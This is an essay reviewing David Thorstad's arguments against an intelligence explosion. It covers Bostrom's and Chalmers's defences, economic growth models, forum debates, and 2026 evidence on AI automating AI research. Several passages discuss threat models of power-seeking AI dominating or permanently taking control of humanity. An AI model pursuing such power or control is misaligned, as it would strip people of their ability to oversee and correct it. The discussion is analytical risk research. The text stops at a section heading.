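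A program whose score goes 1, 2, 4, 8 accelerates in absolute terms, because it gains more points at each step, but its relative growth is steady, because the score always doubles. Steady relative growth is exponential, and it can be too slow for an explosion. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

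Most defenders therefore mean hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, doubles about nine more times by 17.9 months, when it has grown a thousandfold, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom calls the rise from human level to superintelligence a "takeoff", which can be fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

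Accelerating growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time it fitted a hyperbolic curve. A famous model from 1960 implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2026 it is a little over 8 billion. In the figures Thorstad cites, the United Nations projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that defenders of an intelligence explosion can't just extend a recent trend, but have to show that intelligence would keep accelerating while it grew by many orders of magnitude.

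Intelligence has to grow that far because the hypothesis predicts a break in history. The researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. On the EA Forum, under Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, one reader asked why growth had to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. The reply was that brief acceleration gives something like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly like crossing into a black hole. The reader thought this missed the point, because history breaks when people stop being the smartest agents and lose control of their future, however much further the machines then go.

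I think the reader is right that a far smaller gap might be dangerous, though that isn't the hypothesis Chalmers and Bostrom defended. Thorstad told Haimes that he dislikes it when people retreat to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI will grow without accelerating, or will reach human level without going far beyond it. He says this is an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. That is fair, but the narrower the hypothesis he argues against, the less refuting it matters to the question of AI risk.

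Other critics of the hypothesis had said that general intelligence is a confused idea, or that machines will not get near the human level any time soon. Thorstad has some sympathy with both complaints, but for the sake of argument he accepts that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible, and he sets aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. He disputes the rate of growth that the hypothesis predicts, and gives five reasons.

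### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad begins by arguing that the claim that intelligence will undergo sustained hyperbolic growth is extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before one looks at the specific evidence for it. He thinks defenders therefore need many excellent reasons to expect such growth, beyond showing that it is possible or offering a few suggestive considerations. Until they have those reasons, he thinks low confidence is appropriate.

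Some people in the field may not find the claim so extraordinary. In a footnote to the working paper, Thorstad reported a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a weakened form of the explosion argument a probability above 40%. The journal version still cites the survey but leaves out these figures. Researchers' guesses about superintelligence are not strong evidence, but they make it harder to assume that everyone starts from a very low probability.

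His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Many economists think research is like fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

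Computer chips are an example closer to AI. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The industry maintained the pace of doubling by spending far more money and employing far more researchers.

AI systems doing research might escape this decline in productivity if human limitations caused it. Thorstad allows that there is "a sliver of truth" in this, since people have to master an ever larger body of knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But he thinks the main cause is that the easy discoveries are made first, whoever does the research. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

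How much more intelligent an AI could become by redesigning itself depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose that its first redesign makes it 10% more intelligent, and that each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, so 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%. The AI never becomes three times as intelligent as it was at the start. If each gain is only a hundredth smaller than the last, it ends up about 17,000 times as intelligent. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the first rules out an explosion. The evidence from drugs, crops and chips makes it reasonable to expect diminishing returns in AI research, but it doesn't show which of the two cases AI would resemble.

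Thorstad then discusses bottlenecks, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a job has ten steps of an hour each and nine become instantaneous, the job still takes an hour, so it is only ten times faster. Some parts of AI, such as search algorithms, may already be near their best because mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on them for a very long time. Hardware depends on mines, factories, equipment and power stations, which will not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

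When Harris (2024) condensed the paper for the EA Forum in *Summary*, a reader, calebp, objected that the inputs to AI progress can substitute for one another. A laboratory that runs short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. The ten-step example assumes that nobody can get around the slow step, but researchers sometimes can. Another reader, RobertM, thought the argument proved too much, because bottlenecks hadn't kept machines from becoming superhuman at chess. But a chess program can improve by playing against itself, whereas a machine that needs better chips has to wait for a factory to make them. So bottlenecks are a much stronger reason to doubt an explosion that needs new hardware than one that needs only better software.

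Thorstad also argues that physical limits will slow AI progress, again using Moore's law as his example. Engineers can push only so much energy through a chip before it overheats. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects that designers could once ignore begin to matter. Most forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end within the decade or thought it had already ended. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to run into similar obstacles eventually. In the journal version he adds that engineers may find ways around some of them, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

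Thorstad's last reason is that computers' abilities have grown much more slowly than their power. Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for underground oil. In each case, people had used exponentially more computing power, but results had improved only linearly. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, Thorstad adds, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the best chip went from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion. He thinks many readers will find that implausible, and that anyone who believes it should say what they mean by intelligence. If intelligence lags behind hardware, then exponential growth in intelligence needs hardware to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth needs it to grow faster still.

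Whether progress follows a straight line depends on the scale, though. Under the Elo rating system for chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line improves its odds exponentially. A participant in a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book had already raised the problem in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one of the group's weekly posts. Is a computer twice as smart as another if it does twice as many sums in the same time, or is it smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead? There is no scale of intelligence that would settle this.

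Thorstad partly anticipates the difficulty. He invites defenders to propose other measures that show consistent exponential improvement, and says that nobody had offered a plausible one, though researchers have since tried. He also asks them to explain why a higher score on their preferred measure would bring a proportionally greater ability to design AI or to overpower people. I think this second challenge is the better one, because choosing a more favorable scale doesn't answer it.

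### Chalmers and Turing

Thorstad then asks whether the best philosophical defences of the idea overcome his doubts. Chalmers defended what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can always build a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains never shrink. After 73 generations, the latest machine would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first, and if each generation came quickly enough, there would be an intelligence explosion.

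The argument depends mainly on the word "always", which Chalmers supported with a single example. He said that Alan Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad replies that one case can show only that the thesis held at one moment, which nobody denies, and not that it would keep holding through a long series of redesigns. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries still remained, so one would least expect diminishing returns then.

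He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design a computer. So the example shows at most what follows from a difference in design skill. Chalmers said his argument would work just as well with another quantity in place of intelligence, so he could restate it in terms of design skill alone. But the example would still fail, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design skill between Turing and an average person was small.

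These objections succeed, and Chalmers offered surprisingly little support for so strong a premise. They leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's defence in *Superintelligence* is much more detailed, which Thorstad welcomes. Bostrom starts from an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimisation power is high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough, the system's intelligence explodes.

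At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Bostrom calls the point at which the system itself does most of this work the "crossover". The opening post of *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to explain why this matters. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, its staff, who spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time on searches, would save about 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would come hardly any sooner. A company whose products did nearly all of its own work would speed up by almost the full 10%.

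After the crossover, the growth of the system's intelligence depends on recalcitrance. If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance is constant, the rate of growth is proportional to *I* and growth is exponential. Bostrom instead assumes that recalcitrance is 1/*I*, so that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. Dividing effort by 1/*I* makes the rate proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic.

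His figures of 7.5, 17.9 and 18 months follow if people keep contributing a constant effort *c* and the machine adds effort equal to its intelligence, *I*. Its intelligence then grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The figures count months from the crossover, when *I* equals *c*, and *c* is the human effort that would, on its own, double the system's intelligence every 18 months.

So the explosion depends on recalcitrance falling as 1/*I*, and Thorstad looks at what Bostrom says in support of it. He sorts most of the suggestions into two groups. Some are plausible accounts of how AI might improve that don't get anywhere near an explosion:

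- If the first human-level AI were a software copy of a human brain, engineers could soon simplify it to make it run faster, or copy other brains. Bostrom himself concedes that returns might then start to diminish.
- An AI could read far more, perhaps the whole Library of Congress. But humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has taken us only so far.
- Developers could run the AI on more or faster hardware. They have had fifty years of rapid growth in hardware without an explosion.

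The other suggestions mostly restate the hypothesis. Bostrom says that a single clever insight by one programmer might produce superintelligence, and that AI might come to rely on general reasoning and then apply it to its own design. Both are possible, but Thorstad finds no evidence that either is likely.

A participant in the reading group had made a related objection to the suggestions about reading and hardware. A machine's builders would probably have used up any easy gains of this kind by the time it reached human level, since they could give a weaker machine more text or more computers without help from a human-level one. Developers have in fact trained language models on vast quantities of text while the models were still well short of human ability in many ways. The participant, an early reader of the book, thought Bostrom's chapter made only a weak case for a faster takeoff.

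Bostrom offered one piece of historical evidence. He supposed that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months while design effort stays roughly constant, which he said was roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. Recalcitrance would then indeed fall as 1/*I*. Thorstad replies that both suppositions misread the history. The doubling was in transistor counts rather than intelligence, and effort rose so much that by 2014 doubling a chip's capacity took eighteen times as much research as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on Bostrom's own model growth would then be slower than exponential.

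The point about effort is weaker than it looks. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, but the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling, and a doubling adds far more transistors when a chip already has billions. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014. Eighteen times the effort bought about three million times as many new transistors per year, so the effort needed for each new transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. With constant effort, it would have fallen by a factor of three million. The actual fall implies recalcitrance of about 1/*I*^0.8 rather than Bostrom's 1/*I*. The rate of growth would then be proportional to *I*^1.8, and with any power above one, *I* still reaches infinity in a finite time.

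Thorstad's rebuttal therefore rests on his other point, that more transistors don't mean proportionally more intelligence. If one measures intelligence by something like chess ratings, each further step has required more effort than the last, and his conclusion follows. If one measures it by transistor counts, the history is compatible with an explosion even after correcting for the extra effort. Most people would agree with him that a transistor count isn't a measure of intelligence, but a chess rating obviously isn't one either, and the historical evidence doesn't show which is the better stand-in for the ability to design AI.

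### How many separate reasons there are

Some of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt depend on the same facts, and three of them use evidence from the history of the chip industry. The fall in the productivity of chip research is his main evidence that ideas about AI will get harder to find. The heat that chips produce and the tiny size of their transistors are his evidence for physical limits, and the growth in transistor counts helps him to show that intelligence lags behind hardware. These pieces of evidence overlap, since chip research surely became less productive partly because engineers were running into physical limits.

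Some of his other arguments also overlap. The hardware bottlenecks he describes are mostly physical, such as mines and power stations. He considers the objection that computers' abilities may have grown slowly only because each improvement was harder than the last, and answers that this would "merely relocate the problem, not solve it". That is a fair answer to someone who wants to dismiss the slow growth, but if the objection is right, the slow growth and the rising difficulty of improvements count as a single reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

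I count two independent empirical reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. First, extra effort and computing power tend to bring diminishing returns, and the evidence for this comes from several fields besides chips. Second, some of the steps in making better AI happen in the physical world and take time. Physical limits in the strict sense add little to these reasons. They guarantee that growth stops somewhere, but it could stop just above the human level or far beyond it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics permit at least human-level intelligence on very little power.

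The demand for extraordinary evidence is a standard for weighing the other evidence, and it applies only if an intelligence explosion is improbable to begin with. Thorstad's best support for that is the general lesson of the population curve, that accelerating growth tends not to last. His critics answer that economic growth has accelerated over much of human history, and that in some models progress speeds up even though ideas get harder to find.

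In the discussion of Harris's summary, Thorstad wrote that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, because one can always assume stronger growth to compensate. They are one of his five reasons for scepticism, and he was asking for a strong argument that would overcome all five. So the paper shifts the burden of proof, and only some of its evidence bears directly on whether an explosion will happen. RobertM asked what evidence would satisfy him, short of an actual explosion, and the paper doesn't make this very clear. A reasonable answer would be measurements of how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, compared with how quickly that research is getting harder.

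Thorstad's shift of the burden of proof has had some effect, since it is difficult to read his replies to Chalmers and Bostrom and still cite the two philosophers without defending their arguments. But he never says how low "low credence" should be, and the number matters a great deal to people who reason as effective altruists do. Garfinkel put the chance of a sudden jump below 10% and still thought AI safety deserved far more money than it was getting.

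### Risk arguments that do without an explosion

If Thorstad is right, there is less reason for some hopes about AI as well as for the fears. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity to end ageing, poverty and pollution. Some optimists expect people to upload their minds to computers one day, and companies already offer to preserve brains until then. The longer the singularity takes, the more likely such a company is to go bankrupt first. Thorstad also discusses windfall clauses, under which AI companies would promise to share any enormous profits. He thinks these are still worth having, but less urgent if growth is slower.

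In the case for catastrophe, the intelligence explosion lets one project get far enough ahead to control the world and gives the machine abilities that no human institution could resist. Several writers have made arguments that do not depend on an explosion, including Joseph Carlsmith, whose argument concerns AI systems that seek power. Thorstad commends the effort but says these writers face three challenges that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not.

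1. They have to explain how AI would come to dominate. If powerful systems emerge slowly, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to learn and react. Bostrom acknowledged this himself.
2. They have to show that less extraordinary abilities would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Carlsmith relies on such things as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad points out that even someone who set off every nuclear weapon in the world in order to kill everybody would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.
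3. If the danger is further away, they have to explain why anyone should act now. Safety methods for today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might do little for neural networks. Later generations will also know more, and may be richer and have less poverty to deal with.

The demand for an account of how AI would dominate is fair, although an AI wouldn't have to get ahead of every rival if many similar systems shared the same fault. The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but imperfect, because the survivors of a nuclear war could start to rebuild, while a hostile AI could keep working against any survivors. An AI might also take permanent control without killing most people, which would be an existential catastrophe too.

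I find the hurdle about urgency the least convincing. Thorstad attacks a hypothesis about what happens after machines reach roughly the human level, and doubts about it are no reason to expect them to reach that level later. In the surveys he cites, the median respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by about the 2050s, so a slow rise could begin within the working lives of people now choosing a career. The question of whether to leave the problem to later generations arises only for those who expect human-level AI to take much longer.

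## Replies on self-improvement and the evidence since

In one of his blog posts about the singularity paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder to achieve than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even once self-improving AI does all the research. Under Kruus's summary of the paper, a reader correctly replied that this is wrong, though the paper itself avoids the mistake. Progress can speed up even as each step gets harder, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and an AI that improves AI software enlarges its own workforce.

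### When harder steps come faster

Economists have a standard way to write this down. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and several recent papers on AI start from it. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant:

Growth rate of *S* = *L*^λ ÷ *S*^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, each doubling of *S* takes 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research as the one before. The exponent λ measures how research output grows with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but if it is lower, they get less than twice as much done because they duplicate some of each other's work.

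With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows just as Thorstad's blog post says, since each doubling takes 1.74 times as long as the last. Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every time *S* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *L* rises in step with *S*, and the formula becomes:

Growth rate of *S* = *S*^λ ÷ *S*^β = *S*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table uses a λ of 1 and an assumed first doubling time of one year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

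| β | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 24.6 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, though progress slows only in the last. The history of drugs, crops and chips shows that β is above zero, but whether progress slows depends on how far above.

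The acceleration in the top row is also gentle. The doubling time halves only after five doublings, and a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, takes nearly six years rather than happening overnight as in popular stories. If the first doubling took three months instead of a year, all ten would take about 17 months, close to the figure in Bostrom's model. How fast AI is improving when it takes over the research therefore matters about as much as β does.

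Nobody knows λ very well either. Copies of one model may share blind spots, so a thousand of them could get far less done than a thousand different people. If λ were 0.6 and β still 0.8, each doubling would take 1.15 times as long as the last. On the other hand, copies can work on different problems, and they are all equally capable, whereas a company has usually hired its best engineers before its thousandth.

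In a 2024 paper, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways to estimate these returns from data on past software. For programs that solve linear programming problems, such as scheduling an airline's aircraft, their 90% interval for λ ÷ β ran from 0.82 to 2.42. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last at the low end of the interval, and two-thirds as long at the high end. The interval is wide enough to be compatible with both Thorstad's view and that of his critics, and it comes from software that isn't AI.

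### The exchange on the EA Forum

In May 2024, Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch AI, made the economists' reply to Thorstad in a comment on Harris's summary of the paper. He thought Thorstad had conflated a fast takeoff with a slower one that still accelerates. He also cited a 2023 paper in which Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth can be hyperbolic despite strongly diminishing returns. Thorstad answered this objection by saying he had never meant diminishing returns to be decisive.

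Sevilla then argued that the standard models of economic growth supply the strong argument that Thorstad had asked for. They predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and if people can turn economic output into more AI workers. The second condition sets AI apart from human labor, because a richer company can buy chips and run more copies of its software, while a richer country doesn't automatically get more people. Even if AI took no part in science, or couldn't do every job, Sevilla thought growth might reach ten times that of today's leading economies. He added that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history.

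Thorstad replied that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that he was happy to leave the economic question to professional economists. He said most of them regarded an economic singularity as a fringe view, and that Sevilla's institute should publish in a leading economics journal if it disagreed. He also objected that Sevilla had confused accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, with accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. China grew by 10% a year in the 2000s, but steady growth of 10% is only exponential. He called Sevilla's description of the history "deeply misleading", because most past growth was far slower than today's and no period of sustained growth had been faster than exponential.

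Two other readers thought Thorstad drew these lines too sharply. Matthew Barnett saw no real distinction between the two singularities, since economists generally believe technological innovation is the main cause of long-run growth. Ryan Greenblatt said that a move over time from slower to faster growth sounded to him very much like acceleration. Greenblatt has the stronger case about the word "acceleration", but he and Thorstad also disagreed about how growth had risen. If it rose in a few separate jumps, as Thorstad suggested, there is less reason to expect another increase than if it had climbed smoothly.

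Harris, who had written the summary, wasn't convinced by Sevilla either. He wrote that an AI that could do most people's jobs might make the economy grow very fast, but that showing it could overpower everyone would take a further argument. He also pointed out that Erdil and Besiroglu list reasons for doubt, among them that governments might regulate AI and that computers and electricity didn't obviously speed up growth very much. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, wanted to keep the word "singularity" for an intermediate case, in which the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade (about 26% a year). He thought people might remain safely in control throughout.

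The growth models show that progress need not slow as ideas get harder to find, but they don't show that any machine will be orders of magnitude smarter than people. The reader who had corrected Thorstad's blog post admitted this but thought it mattered little in practice, since a world with "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour from AI than from humans" would be strange enough. That seems right as far as danger goes, because a billion competent, hostile engineers would be a serious problem even if none of them was a genius.

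### Chips, experiments and the length of a round

The formula assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments. If better software doubles the supply of AI researchers but they have to share the same chips, their output may rise by much less than double. If it rises 1.4-fold and β is 0.8, each software doubling takes 1.74 ÷ 1.4, or 1.24, times as long as the last, so progress slows down. A shortage of chips can therefore stop a software explosion, even though the explosion needs no new factories.

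The forum reader calebp reported that, according to people inside the laboratories, many ideas might succeed and the job is mostly to test them without using too much computing power. If so, there are many ideas but few tests, which is when extra researchers help least. Better researchers, though, might choose their experiments more cleverly or learn more from small ones. How much that would help is perhaps the most important unknown in the argument, and the past record of human researchers and growing budgets is a poor guide to it.

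In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord raises a more mathematical objection. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice a company has to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time that one such round takes the generation time. However much ability grows in each round, a finite number of rounds can add only a finite amount, so the curve could reach infinity on a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then.

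A singularity requires the rounds of self-improvement to shrink towards nothing fast enough that their total length is finite. If they last 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they add up to two years. If they last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord finds that even a gain of one point per round is enough for a singularity if the rounds shrink fast enough, and that no gain is large enough if they don't.

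He thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short. A system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a new approach to the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. The quick rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing gains soon unless the other parts improve too.

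Ord thus gives Thorstad a new reason to doubt that growth will be hyperbolic, but exponential growth could still be very fast. If each round doubled a system's ability and no round could take less than a month, growth would settle at twelve doublings a year, about a 4,000-fold improvement. Ord considers something like this plausible, with growth starting at a human pace, accelerating as AI shortens the rounds, settling at a steady and much faster pace, and finally reaching a plateau. The plateau could come well below the limits of intelligence, because the chips, the training data or the design of the first system might hold growth back.

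He also argues that measurements such as those for linear programming can't decide the question, because whether growth becomes vertical depends on returns over the whole curve, and strong returns in one stretch can give way to weak ones later. Thorstad made much the same objection to Chalmers's Turing example. But the point can also be used to defend the hypothesis, since weak returns now don't prove that returns will always be weak.

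### Measures that do grow exponentially

Thorstad had challenged defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that improves exponentially. An obvious candidate now is the "time horizon" from METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

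The horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the newest models had by then reached.

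METR's measure has grown exponentially for years, so in that narrow sense the challenge has been met. But it may not measure what the argument needs. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. METR says its tasks can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, with or without a manager's feedback, because none of them involves going back and forth with a person.

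Ord compares the horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work. It will finish half of all tasks that last 69 minutes, so its horizon is 69 minutes. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon becomes 693 minutes. Reliability per minute has risen only from 99% to 99.9%, but the horizon has grown tenfold. A program that never made mistakes on such tasks would have an infinite horizon and might still be unable to learn a new skill or have an original idea. Real AI systems don't fail at a constant rate, but the example shows how easily a modest-looking gain in reliability can become a huge gain in the horizon.

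The faster doubling since 2024 could be a sign that AI is starting to speed up its own development. It could also be a single increase in the growth rate, which Thorstad would call accelerated rather than accelerating growth. METR thinks there is a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI able to do anything a person can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. But it points out that the AI Futures timelines model, a well-known forecast, is highly sensitive to how much faster than exponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this.

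One also cannot judge returns from a rising curve without knowing the inputs. Over the same years companies greatly increased the computing power, money and staff they devoted to AI. Thorstad claimed that abilities lag behind inputs, and exponential growth in the horizon is compatible with that if the inputs grew exponentially too. It would count against him more directly if the horizon kept growing at the same pace after spending levelled off.

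François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test intelligence, which he thinks of as the ability to learn new things efficiently. To solve his puzzles, the test-taker has to work out an unfamiliar rule from very little information. That makes the test a better candidate for "intelligence" than a list of software jobs. AI systems have scored about 98% on the first version. The third version uses small interactive worlds, which people can solve completely. The best AI score on it was about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

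That is astonishing progress, and anyone who took the first scores as evidence of a lasting barrier was wrong within months. The scores still can't show exponential growth, because a percentage stops at 100. The best score has risen 125-fold since March and can't double again. The odds of success have no ceiling, and on that scale the best system improved about 330-fold between March and September. But on the day that Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the task. The odds were almost 600 times higher with that harness. Odds are therefore a poor scale for intelligence, since changing the connecting software raised them more than six months of research did.

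### AI at work on AI

None of these tests measures the feedback loop itself. Measuring it requires knowing how much AI research AI is doing, and most of the figures come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It reported in September, in an index of research automation, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

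A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is steep, but its effect on the pace of research could be much smaller. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't affect the rest, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The true speedup might be higher, since AI also helps people with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, since people have to supervise it and check the results. The amount of code AI writes is an even worse guide, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

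By the same arithmetic, a slow start is weak evidence against an explosion later. If AI did 99% of the work, research would run a hundred times as fast. Nearly all of the speed-up comes with the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest to automate.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in. Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original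 authors rejected both results.

Two cases are very few, but they fit the rest of the evidence. AI has become very good at the engineering part of research and is much less reliable at judging what to try and whether an answer is good. If judgement stays scarce, it will slow the rest of the research. Ord thinks governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the long training runs. If each model helped to produce its successor sooner, without a matching rise in chips or staff, the feedback loop would be operating.

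### What the defenders still defend

Some philosophers have responded to the criticism by defending a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could still quickly change AI systems' capabilities in ways that matter for safety, and that this possibility is credible enough to take seriously.

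In October 2025, Thorstad complained to Haimes about this kind of retreat, adding that people who defend a "weak" version cite nobody for the definition. He granted that there are mathematical counter-models, including one from Epoch AI, but said he met them less often. Ord's argument is a reason to answer the weaker claim separately. If AI merely made progress ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, safety researchers, companies and governments would have to deal with a decade of advances each year.

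In the same interview Thorstad said he was disheartened by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated research quickly leads to superintelligence. He thought its authors were serious people who could have done better, and that on a close look the arguments "really weren't there". He suspected that most of its readers saw it on Twitter and at best skimmed the home page. He said this before Anthropic published its index and before the 2026 time horizons, so he was judging the scenario's reasoning, not the later evidence.

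Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), a newer objection, concedes much more of the scenario than Thorstad does. It accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs there is no record of the work itself, only writing about it. The internet holds vast amounts of code but no comparable record of negotiations with rebels or of start-ups raising money. AIs doing research in isolation would therefore improve their scores on their company's tests without knowing whether the gains carried over to the outside world.

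He thinks simulations wouldn't solve this, because much of the missing information doesn't exist until real customers, voters or opponents react. He mentions that even in programming, where results are easy to check, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on a popular test. He answers the reply that a system could learn very fast once released by arguing that nobody can perfect a method of learning without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

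Reed admits to making "bombastic claims", and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible or that the world will look normal in fifty years. If he is right, companies that want to improve AI would have to use it throughout the economy, which is the gradual, public route that Garfinkel expected. His argument is weakest where a computer can check success by itself. A system can practise hacking other computers inside a data centre and get immediate feedback, so its hacking could become dangerous long before it could run a company.

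## Why a higher risk can make risk reduction worth less

Most of the arguments so far concern how likely an AI catastrophe is, but Thorstad thinks the case for prevention often gets weaker as the probability rises. Both sides tend to assume the opposite, so believers defend high estimates and sceptics attack them. Thorstad assumes a risk of about 20% this century, a position he calls existential risk pessimism, and argues that it undermines the claim that lowering the risk has astronomically high expected value.

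Thorstad set out the argument in a GPI working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and *Philosophy and Public Affairs* accepted a revised version, *High risk, low reward*. He used a basic model devised by Ord, who is on the other side of the debate and puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Ord included a short version of the model in *The Precipice*, and Tom Adamczewski had earlier written a longer account of it as a student.

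### A danger that never passes

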